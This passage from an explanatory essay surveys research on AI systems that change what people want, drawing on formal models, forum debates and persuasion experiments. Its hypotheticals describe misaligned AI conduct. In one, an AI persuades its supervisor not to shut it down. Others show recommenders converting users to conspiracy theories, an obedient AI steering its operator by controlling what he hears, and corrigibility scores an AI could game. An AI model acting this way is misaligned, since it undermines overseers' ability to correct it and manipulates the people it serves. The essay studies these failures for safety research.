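A myopic AI considers only the present step, so it has no reason to accept a loss now to make Bob easier to satisfy later. It still does harm when influence brings an immediate reward. Ambitious Derek immediately approves of a push towards poetry, and a reader may enjoy a misleading headline before he loses trust in the site. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system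 on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

Under the privileged rule, the designer picks one view as the right one, such as what the person would want on idealised reflection. The rule may work well if the choice is good, but choosing Derek's ambition, for example, would still make him a miserable poet. Someone also has to make the choice and find out what the chosen view implies.

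### The policy that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for unambiguously desirable. A policy passes this test if every view the person could come to hold ranks it at least as high as doing nothing:

E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π₀] for every θ in Θ

The "Pareto" part means that the AI may not choose a policy if another policy that passes scores higher by one view and no lower by any other. Suppose Taylor is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. If the AI steers Taylor towards cooking, the future cook will be delighted, and the future teacher would still have preferred cooking to staying stuck. The same holds if the AI steers Taylor towards teaching, so it may encourage either career but may not leave Taylor stuck.

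Doing nothing is the only policy acceptable under both of Bob's views, because by his original view each showing of a conspiracy theory scores 110 points lower than doing nothing. Converted Bob would hate that policy, but the test compares each policy with inaction, so inaction always passes. The test therefore favours the status quo. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI can't do anything acceptable under every view, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

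In the supervisor's case, the AI may not talk her out of shutting it down under the test, because in the morning she thought it should be off. But it also may not tell her about the hospital if that would change her mind. To avoid this, the modeller has to treat learning a fact differently from gaining a new preference. Carroll and colleagues think it would be right to separate the two but very hard, because the reward functions that developers can learn in practice mix them.

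Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD alone becomes trivial. They would give an AI a limited budget of influence, measured against a baseline policy, and constrain it further by people's preferences about their own preferences. This would still allow the kind of influence that teachers and therapists have. But the budget limits only how much an AI changes someone, so an appeal to guilt might use no more of it than a good argument. The further constraints would help, unless the AI could also change what the person wants to want, as it did in the supervisor's second hour.

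### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

Since converting Bob pays only from the third step, a designer might hope to prevent it by making the AI plan less far ahead. Theorem 1 of the paper shows why long horizons are dangerous under the real-time rule. It covers cases that meet these conditions:

- The numbers of states, views and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance.
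- The person has only two possible views and starts with the original one.
- A particular action, in a state that the AI can reach, changes her view, and she can never change back.

Let r̄ be the average score per step in the long run, s₀ the starting state, and s′ the state just after the AI has changed her. Suppose some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where π′ ranges over all the policies that never change her view, and ε is a fixed positive amount. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is best by real-time scoring changes her view.

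The proof works because the AI loses reward only once but keeps gaining afterwards. It needs a certain number of steps to reach the right state and change the person, and whatever reward it loses in those steps doesn't affect its long-run average. After that, it gains on average more than ε per step over any policy that leaves her as she was. For example, if the AI lost 1,000 points by changing her and then gained one extra point per step, it would make up the loss in 1,000 steps. There are finitely many policies without influence, so over a long enough horizon, changing her beats all of them.

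Bob's case follows the same pattern, but it falls just outside the theorem because doing nothing restores his original view. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, cover the other seven rules, or show that an AI in training would find the best policy.

A short planning horizon removes some kinds of influence. An AI can't learn a ten-step plan if its training episodes last five steps, and it has no reason to start a plan that will be rewarded only after the episode ends. But a short horizon can also leave the later harms of influence out of the AI's planning. Clickbait attracts attention at first but erodes trust over time, so an AI that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon might, however, let a system learn how to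 make its users addicted.

Sometimes influence is the best choice only at intermediate planning horizons. In another of the paper's examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing always earns 1. Influence has the higher total only if the AI plans for between 6 and 15 steps. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. So a designer who adjusts the horizon to remove one kind of influence may introduce another.

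### People who resist or leave

Influence never fails in these examples, but the arguments about superpersuasion leave open whether an AI could steer people so reliably. Earlier models of recommender systems assumed that recommended content always influences the people who see it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a model in which some users resist by using the platform less when they notice their opinions drifting.

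Suppose Bob resists, so that each attempt to convert him has only a one in ten chance of working. A failed attempt scores minus 100 and leaves him as he was, while a converted Bob stays converted as long as the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. A first attempt would then raise the AI's total score only if it plans at least 14 steps ahead, compared with three when influence never failed. Bob's resistance delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because an AI that plans far enough ahead can wait for the reward.

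Now suppose Bob also stops using the system for good after a failed attempt to influence him, so the AI earns nothing more from him. At the same odds, trying to influence him always lowers the AI's expected reward, however far ahead it plans. A one in ten chance of earning 100 per step is worth 10 per step on average, which is what the AI would have earned by leaving him alone, and making the attempt also reduces its reward. In this example, being ready to leave protects Bob better than being hard to persuade. But it protects him only if he notices the attempt and has somewhere else to go, and an AI that could convert him half the time would still earn more on average by trying.

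### The same mathematics for a good change and a bad one

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's scores for doing nothing come from this example, and the two examples have the same states, actions, scores and transitions.

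Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the mathematics can do both, because the two cases are mathematically the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that might meet either person, and point out that any general rule would get one of the two wrong. Some people would object, also on non-mathematical grounds, that a nudge Diana doesn't want at the time may be paternalistic.

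The two cases may look identical only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them, such as the fact that Bob's conversion, unlike Diana's workout, impairs his grasp of the evidence. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could ever include everything that matters morally. Designers would also have to decide what matters before adding it, so the judgement about which influence is legitimate would still come from outside the model.

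The model also cannot directly represent what someone thinks about being changed. Its reward functions score the AI's actions and the resulting states, but not the change from one view to another. The supervisor might not mind wanting the AI to stay on, but still resent having been talked into wanting it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses which changes are legitimate when people's moral judgements differ from one occasion to another. It suggests that an AI should follow a change if the later judgements are well formed, and might ignore one if the person had stopped deliberating over all the information in front of them. By that test, the AI should respect a change of mind that came from learning about the hospital. The test is harder to apply if the AI also chose which information to show her.

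Kanwal and Tran question the more basic assumption that a person has a definite reward function at each moment. Drawing on decades of psychology, they argue that people have several layers of preference at once, from momentary wants to lasting values, and often work out what they prefer only when someone asks. Tired Diana may want to stay on the couch and also value being fit, so treating her as two people who take turns misses that she has both preferences at once. If asking a question can shape the answer, an AI that asks the supervisor what she wants may already be influencing her.

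An AI may still be able to help people whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because friends and teachers often help people through such changes acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count. But friends can use knowledge of the person that a scoring rule leaves out, and they usually advise a few people at a time, not millions.

A more radical response is to give the AI a goal other than satisfying people's preferences. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI should maximise people's long-term power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, because their actual goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty. This objective is meant to give the AI reasons to follow orders, remain corrigible and avoid irreversible changes. Such an AI would have no reason to make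 Bob easier to please. But it might also have no reason to avoid turning him into a conspiracy theorist, if conspiracy theorists can achieve as many possible goals as anyone else.

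## Attempts to design AI that helps without manipulating

If a hospital relies on an AI overnight, a supervisor who wants to shut the AI down ought to know that, and the AI may be her only source for it. Once she knows, she may no longer want to shut it down. Useful advice often changes what people want, so designers can't simply forbid an AI to change it. They have to allow good advice while ruling out manipulation, but philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation that designers could build in.

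*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) reviews the main attempts to find a workable rule. Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it learns and forms motives somewhat as a human brain does, and he thinks none of the attempts solves that problem. Some might still work for other kinds of AI, or work well enough.

### Keeping people's values as they would have been

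Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He tried to score it with a formula:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the values of the person the AI serves. Empowerment is how much more power she has than if the AI had done nothing. The other factor, sim, compares the values she is likely to have under the two policies. It equals 1 if they are the same and 0 if they don't overlap.

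For Harms, a person has power if what she does affects whether she gets what she values. In his example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders pizza nine times in ten. If her servants bring what she orders only 70 per cent of the time, her power is about 31 points. If they always bring it, her power rises to about 57. If they instead ignore her orders, read her body language and always serve her favourite food, she eats pizza every night but has no power, because her decisions don't affect what she gets.

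An AI might also increase Alice's power by changing her values. To discourage this, Harms multiplies the empowerment score by sim, which falls when her values are changed. If an AI doubled its empowerment score but lowered sim from 1 to 0.4, its total would fall by a fifth.

Harms admits that the penalty is too broad, since it would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy with someone. A reader pointed out that the AI would also lose points for protecting Alice from a propagandist who would otherwise have won her over, even if she asked it to. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even win her over on the propagandist's behalf. He suggested comparing each moment with one in which the AI froze for a minute. A minute's inaction would hardly alter Alice's values, so the AI could safely build her a refuge from propaganda. But the AI's own influence during any single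 minute would also be small, so this comparison might miss a change it brought about over a year.

Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that he wants to protect people's ultimate values, not their plans. His AI could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it couldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs to change how much you care about them. By this standard, the AI may tell the supervisor about the hospital if she already cares about patients. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to respect the distinction. Harms himself worries that an AI could warp his values with a series of true facts.

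Harms later found a worse fault in the other half of the formula, which measures a person's power. It takes how well things go when her orders express some other set of values, judged by those values, and subtracts how well things go when her orders match her own values. An AI that knew both her orders and her values could therefore raise its score by obeying her when they differed and making the world as bad as possible when they matched, which is the usual case. Harms now treats the formula as a cautionary tale, though he still considers corrigibility the most promising goal. He would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples, starting with a few narrow tasks for which people can list what manipulation would look like, and teach it to stay passive everywhere else.

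Another reader suggested allowing an AI as much influence as is normal for the task. If Alice asked it to teach her philosophy, the AI would neither protect her existing opinions nor choose its explanations to produce particular new ones. Harms liked the idea but saw a loophole. A propagandist might offer the AI resources in return for influencing Alice, and the AI could use all of its permitted influence on his behalf.

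### Steering towards what people would conclude for themselves

A designer could instead compare the person with how she would be after idealised reflection. Yudkowsky's version of this for humanity as a whole, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, as far as their wishes would then agree. An AI then counsels someone if it moves her towards the conclusions she would reach on reflection, and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. Unlike Harms's penalty, this lets an AI teach, for example by talking a man out of a conspiracy theory that he would reject if he thought about it properly.

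The approach works only if reflection reaches a definite conclusion. Byrnes wonders whether a person with unlimited time to think would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. One reader thinks people have contradictory desires that reflection wouldn't make coherent. The approach may also conflict with corrigibility, because an AI that was sure its supervisor would eventually want it running could ignore her when she tried to turn it off.

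Another reader of Byrnes's post describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, that doesn't depend on a single ideal self. The AI considers every possible action and the future self each would produce. It takes an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve of it. Suppose the AI could show you an advertisement so persuasive that you would be glad to see the world filled with paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of your possible future selves never see it, and they can ask an honest AI what the world would be like if you had. They would hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show you the advertisement.

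Averaging across a person's possible selves is less strict than requiring all of them to approve, but someone has to decide how much each self counts. Suppose an experience would raise your concern for cats by one point, and no experience would do the same for dogs. Your average concern for cats rises by half a point if the selves who have had the experience count for half, but hardly moves if the designer treats the experience as a rare accident. The reader expects the method to give terrible results with extremely intelligent AI if only human selves do the judging, but thinks people could hand the judging to a trustworthy AI before AI becomes that intelligent.

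### Informing people without aiming at a result

Perhaps an AI could supply information without having any preference about what people end up wanting. Its supervisor might still change her mind, but not because the AI chose its words to make her do so. Byrnes thinks this is close to the ordinary idea of respecting someone's choice. But he also thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover and explain surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and an AI can't explain a difficult idea well if it doesn't care whether anyone understands. He wants something like a disagreeable nerd who notices when someone is confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI is trying to change people's beliefs, which can also change what they want.

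A reader replied that an AI could aim to make sure people understood the evidence and arguments, without aiming for agreement. If they then dismissed a good argument because of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to work around it. In the supervisor's case, the AI might explain the hospital's needs and the security report until she could accurately state the case for each option. Its score would depend on how accurately she did this, and it would gain nothing from her leaving it on. This seems to me the most practical of these ideas, because a designer can test understanding separately from agreement. But this approach wouldn't stop the AI from choosing which subjects to explain.

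Another reader would allow an AI to influence beliefs only in certain ways that depend on the situation. If people asked for help writing the rules for AI behaviour, it could answer their questions without considering how the answers would affect the rules. If it thought a rule was a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why, but it shouldn't frame the whole discussion to get people to change the rule.

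Sincerity doesn't protect against this, because a conspiracy theorist may also be a patient, well-meaning nerd who wants you to understand. He can't tell that he is the one who is wrong.

### Limiting an AI's effects

A designer might try to deter manipulation by penalising an AI for large effects of any kind, since changing a person's goals can affect everything she does afterwards. Byrnes objects that good advice can have equally large effects. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that he has a treatable cancer may change the patient's plans for years. The penalty could also miss manipulation that has almost no effect on the world, such as an AI shaming someone into buying a different sandwich.

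One reader would instead build an AI that places no value on anything more than about five years away, so that it would have no reason to begin a slow transformation of the world. This might prevent some disasters, but persuasion can be quick, and the AI needed only an hour with the supervisor.

Another suggestion, from a reader, is to ask AI for tools and leave the decisions to people. For example, an AI could design a better battery from parts that engineers can understand, which would give people more power without advising them how to use it. The reader argues that the dilemma arises only when people hand over part of their decision-making. This is a good reason to keep an AI's job narrow where possible, but an AI that only provides tools would not give the advice that Byrnes considers most important.

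### Letting people judge which influence is acceptable

An AI might learn from people which conversations they consider acceptable, rather than rely on a definition of manipulation. Most people can recognise a guilt trip without being able to define manipulation. Byrnes specifies that people should judge a conversation before it happens, because a brainwashed person is by definition happy afterwards to have been brainwashed.

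One reader connects this with a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. We normally trust our future opinions more than our present ones because we expect to have learned something by then, but we don't trust opinions we would form while drunk or while someone was deliberately making us doubt our sanity. Many people refuse heroin for a similar reason, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. The reader calls a change legitimate if we would defer to it in this way, and thinks an AI could learn the difference by training to predict where people's own slow but trustworthy thinking would lead. Manipulating people would corrupt what the AI was trying to predict. The method needs some thinking that nobody has corrupted yet, and the reader admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

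Byrnes's main worry is that the judgements themselves could shift. Suppose an AI wants to maximise people's pleasure while respecting social norms. It can't drug everyone today, because people would object. But it could encourage slightly more indulgent norms each year, always obeying the current ones, until hardly anyone objected to the drugging. He isn't certain this would happen, because an AI that cared enough about norms might notice the pattern and disapprove of it.

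### Byrnes's argument from free will

Byrnes tries to explain why a definition is so hard to find. In his view, people in the modern West usually picture a decision as starting with the person, as though nothing had caused her to want what she wants. When they are shown what caused a desire, it feels less fully theirs. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach made him want lunch may feel slightly like a puppet.

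The ordinary idea of manipulation assumes that an action can be traced back to a will that nothing else caused. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and treat you as his instrument. If you press it after honest advice, they trace it back to your own will. But according to Byrnes, biology, upbringing and circumstances cause even our deepest wants, so an AI has no uncaused starting point to find and protect.

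He thinks this matters more as AI improves. An AI with an accurate model of the supervisor could predict how each sentence would affect her, much as a programmer predicts how a change will affect software. The idea of letting her decide for herself would matter less and less in that model, so an instruction not to manipulate her might hardly constrain the AI's plans. People already behave a little like this. Those who become good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation, and the famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

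A concept can still be valid when the theory behind it is wrong, so Byrnes also looks for a replacement theory that doesn't depend on free will. One candidate defines an agent as something whose goals we can predict better than its actions, as when we expect a chess champion to win without knowing which moves she will make. But a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent in this sense if she pursued them ingeniously. Byrnes finds no replacement that works, and his current guess is that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment have no precise definition that would be useful in designing AI. He says this guess concerns brain-like AI, not today's language models.

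The argument is stronger against some definitions than others. As with Pereboom's argument, giving up free will doesn't mean giving up every such distinction. One reader gave the example of deception, in which A tells H something false or incomplete, predictably gives H a mistaken belief, and so gets H to do what A wants. This description uses beliefs, preferences and causes, but no uncaused will. Byrnes replied that he had meant only to show that a definition might not exist, and that his case rests on the failure of the alternatives. The reader's description handles Bob's button, but it doesn't cover an AI that changes someone's values while leaving all her beliefs accurate.

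Another reader proposed that persuasion is counsel if it benefits the person persuaded, and manipulation if it harms that person and benefits the persuader. Under that definition, an AI could lie to the supervisor for her own good without manipulating her.

In a more ambitious reply, one reader suggests that a natural definition does exist, and that people already rely on it without knowing what it is. Any general intelligence has to break large problems into smaller ones. A man planning to buy food may tie a string round his finger as a reminder, but he doesn't consider making himself sick so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Somehow he plans his shopping without interfering with his other goals. If minds need such a rule to work, an advanced AI might have one that designers could extend to its dealings with people. Byrnes thinks the man simply keeps his wider goals in the back of his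 mind. The reader admits that the argument doesn't tell us what the rule is.

### Whether human judgement is good enough

Several readers accepted that there is no sharp line but argued that this isn't fatal. Some cases are clear, and people can judge the rest. A user could tell an obedient AI not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases so she could decide. She might not get the future she would like best, but she could get one she liked a great deal, both beforehand and afterwards.

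In the discussion that followed, one reader imagined an AI that mostly obeys its user but also slightly wants a world full of pink ponies. The defender of human judgement thought an honest AI would admit that it planned to keep describing ponies attractively, and the user could then tell it to stop. If she didn't mind and eventually came to want ponies, the defender considered that acceptable, since she evidently liked them.

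The critic replied that he would not want such an AI even if nothing he caught it doing seemed manipulative at the time, because it would be searching for whatever led to the most ponies without provoking an objection. It might steer him away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for someone else to ask it. He would call the whole process severe manipulation if he saw it from outside, even though the version of him going through it would not.

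The critic and the defender disagree about what the AI is trying to do. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating its user will use all its intelligence to notice when it might, and her judgement will help in doubtful cases. But if the AI wants ponies and treats her objections as obstacles, it will use its intelligence to avoid them. The defender concedes that it is hard to train an AI to have the right motive, so human judgement is good enough only if developers have already solved much of the problem.

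### Asking before changing what people want

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore attacks a well-known kind of story in which an AI built to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that an AI so confused about its goal would be too incoherent to count as superintelligent. In the discussion of his essay, a reader suggested that the AI could reach the same result less violently by using "choice engineering" to make people want the drip and then giving it to them.

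Loosemore replied that he saw no evidence that an AI could do this, and that the story left out an obvious safeguard. The AI should first ask people whether they consent to having their choices engineered so that they accept things they would now refuse. He argued that they would say no, and that a checking program could stop the AI from going ahead without their agreement.

The reader gave two reasons why asking might not help. The AI's plan could be too complicated for anyone to understand, or it could proceed in small steps. People agree to tasty food, then to slightly tastier food, and so on, until they agree to the drip. If each meal is 5 per cent more pleasant than the last, fifty such steps make the food more than eleven times as pleasant. Loosemore complained that his opponents treated the AI as all-powerful whenever that suited their argument. That is a fair reply to the claim that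 an AI could make people want anything, but the food example doesn't require an all-powerful AI.

An advance veto lets a person judge a change by the values she has before the AI alters them, so the AI can't justify the change by pointing to an approval that it produced. Like the smoker's advance consent, the veto works best for a single change that the AI can describe plainly.

Consent is harder to get when the AI changes what someone wants in small steps, but a designer could require it to ask about where the steps will probably lead as well as about the next one. Few people would accept the first meal if they knew that the AI expected the series to end with a drip. The AI would have to forecast the result, report it honestly, and recognise that it is engineering choices. An AI that regards its remarks to the supervisor as ordinary advice won't ask permission to make them. But if it had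 to ask before every remark that might affect what she wants, she would soon stop reading the requests.

### An obedient AI that corrupts its operators

An AI can obey perfectly and still manipulate the person it obeys. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI that does exactly what its human leader tells it but controls what the leader hears, and so influences what he tells it to do. An observer would see the leader making decisions and the AI carrying them out. The post compares this to recommendation algorithms, although those systems know much less about each user and have fewer ways to influence him.

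The AI in that post sounds cunning, but a well-meaning one could do similar harm. Another forum discussion imagines a messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers and does whatever they ask. They have every chance to object, and they end up in permanent bliss without ever having thought about animal suffering. If they had thought about it beforehand, they would have wanted to do something about it.

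Some readers thought obedience would still help a great deal. For example, people can stop an obedient AI after its first serious mistake and ask it to explain its plans. These readers also suggested limiting the AI's abilities or confining it to a narrow subject. The thought experiment's author came to think limiting its power was more practical than he had assumed. But he found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to obey them properly and was brilliant at engineering or strategy, yet remained poor at persuasion. Byrnes similarly doubts that an AI could be kept socially clueless, since a sufficiently capable one would eventually learn to understand people.

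It also matters whether an obedient AI acts on a person's wishes or on their instructions. Harms imagines that on Monday he wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain to achieve this. An AI that acts on his wishes might do it anyway, while one that acts on his instructions would leave his brain alone until he told it otherwise. For the same reason, it is safer for an AI to wait until the supervisor asks for help in changing her mind than to infer that she would welcome it.

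### Norms for an AI's role

All these proposals assume that an AI should serve or protect a person's preferences, present or ideal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should give up that assumption. They point out that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. Preferences can also differ between settings, so it isn't clear which ones an AI should match.

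"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems could follow different norms, so people wouldn't have to agree on one set of values for a single powerful AI.

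This approach suits the supervisor's case. The hospital, her employer and the public might agree that a system facing shutdown should report who depends on it and which backups exist, answer questions, and say nothing about whether it should stay on. We would not need to know her true preferences or define manipulation in general to see that an hour of talk about one tired nurse breaks this rule. Human professions have similar rules. A doctor can follow a rule to describe the alternatives to an operation without first settling what autonomy is.

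The difficulty returns for roles with fewer limits, such as a tutor or companion, which are supposed to influence people. Whoever interprets a norm like "be a good assistant" has to decide where counsel ends and manipulation begins. An AI that helped negotiate the norms could also influence the people negotiating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research programme and leave much of this open. Still, people can write down a norm before a conversation and check the transcript against it afterwards, which they can't do with an ideal self.

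### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences at the centre but would have designers govern how they change. Their mathematical sketch separates a person's preferences from her beliefs, and what the AI does from the way designers let it present information and ask questions. If people change their minds because of a misleading menu, for example, the designers may be at fault even if the AI chose well from the options they gave it. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints, and each one leaves a gap:

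| Constraint | What it requires | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | The AI could reduce conflict by weakening the values that object |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back at the end | The AI has helped to shape the person who looks back |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to a chosen baseline | It limits good and bad influence alike |
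| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect preferences | Guilt can change a want without making any belief less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep the person's options open when the AI is unsure what she wants | Her options include what she may come to believe and want, which is hard to measure |

The constraints are stronger together than separately. An AI that produced its own approval might satisfy reflective endorsement, for example, but it could do so only within the limit on influence. A great deal therefore depends on that limit, which Kanwal and Tran define in two parts:

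Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, and d measures the distance between her expected preferences under the AI's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. B is the total budget, and δ_max is the largest distance allowed at any single step. For an AI that teaches, the baseline could be what a human tutor would do rather than inaction. Ordinary teaching would then use little of the budget.

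Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, it penalizes lasting changes more. A lesson that moves someone one unit from the baseline for 100 days gets a penalty of 100, while a trick that moves her five units for a single day gets a penalty of 5. As written, δ_max limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. And because the formula compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to make her love or hate something might show no influence. Designers could probably correct these faults by penalizing only new changes and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

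Choosing the numbers would be harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the baseline and how to measure distance, and an AI can only infer people's preferences from what they say and do. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because helping that person may mean changing those preferences. They would make the requirements stricter for systems with more influence. A spelling checker might face almost none, while a companion that someone talks to every day for years would face strict ones.

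## Experiments on how far AI moves people and whether they can resist

In a formal model, the modeller decides how easy Bob is to convert. To find out how easily real people change, researchers ask them what they think, let them talk to an AI for a few minutes, and ask again. Most of these experiments measure beliefs, political attitudes or a single choice, so they reveal little about the deeper values that manipulators replace in philosophers' examples. They also test whether AI persuades better than human experts and what helps people resist it.

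### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with five kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or an AI such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and the researchers didn't tell the participant which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

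| Human persuaders | Who they were | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
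| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, picked the proposals they expected to argue best and received £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. The top performer among them could win £1,000, and they also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI. The AI still moved people further, by about 13 points on average, while the best human, a coached debater, moved them by an estimated 9.9 points.

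This is strong evidence that AI can out-persuade experts by text when the two sides are strangers, but much weaker evidence that it can move most people. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter moved 52 points and the rest didn't move. Among participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. So about half the opponents still didn't support it after talking to the strongest persuader in the study, and some of those who switched may have been only mildly opposed.

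Attitudes to election candidates can be harder to shift. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Few people changed how they planned to vote. The effect was larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less.

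Earlier comparisons found no clear advantage for AI over humans. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero and could easily be chance. But the studies used different models and tasks, so the average can be near zero even if AI did better in some of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also used mostly newer models, and instructed the models to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

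### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

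Someone can give away a sum as small as a pound without coming to care more about children abroad, and an AI that changes attitudes may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across different models, kinds of conversation and persuasion strategies. Conversations that taught people more changed their attitudes more, but did not lead to more action. Talking to an AI still raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

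The supervisor might therefore leave the AI on without believing she should, perhaps because pressing the switch had come to feel unkind. Or she might accept all its arguments and press the switch anyway. A questionnaire about her opinions would be a poor predictor of whether she would press it.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving the debaters a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

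Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

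A conversation with the slowed AI was about as persuasive as one with a well-prepared expert, although the AI wrote more replies, averaging 6.4 per conversation to the coached debaters' 4.7. Its lead at full speed seems to have come from making more claims, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people moved. Participants also thought the slowed AI made weaker arguments and taught them less, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much.

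The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the messages persuasive. If they did, each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. None of these explanations requires the AI to know a listener's hidden weaknesses. No experiment has tested an AI that studies years of the supervisor's messages and rehearses on a simulation of her, but these results show that current systems can beat experts at persuasion without anything like that.

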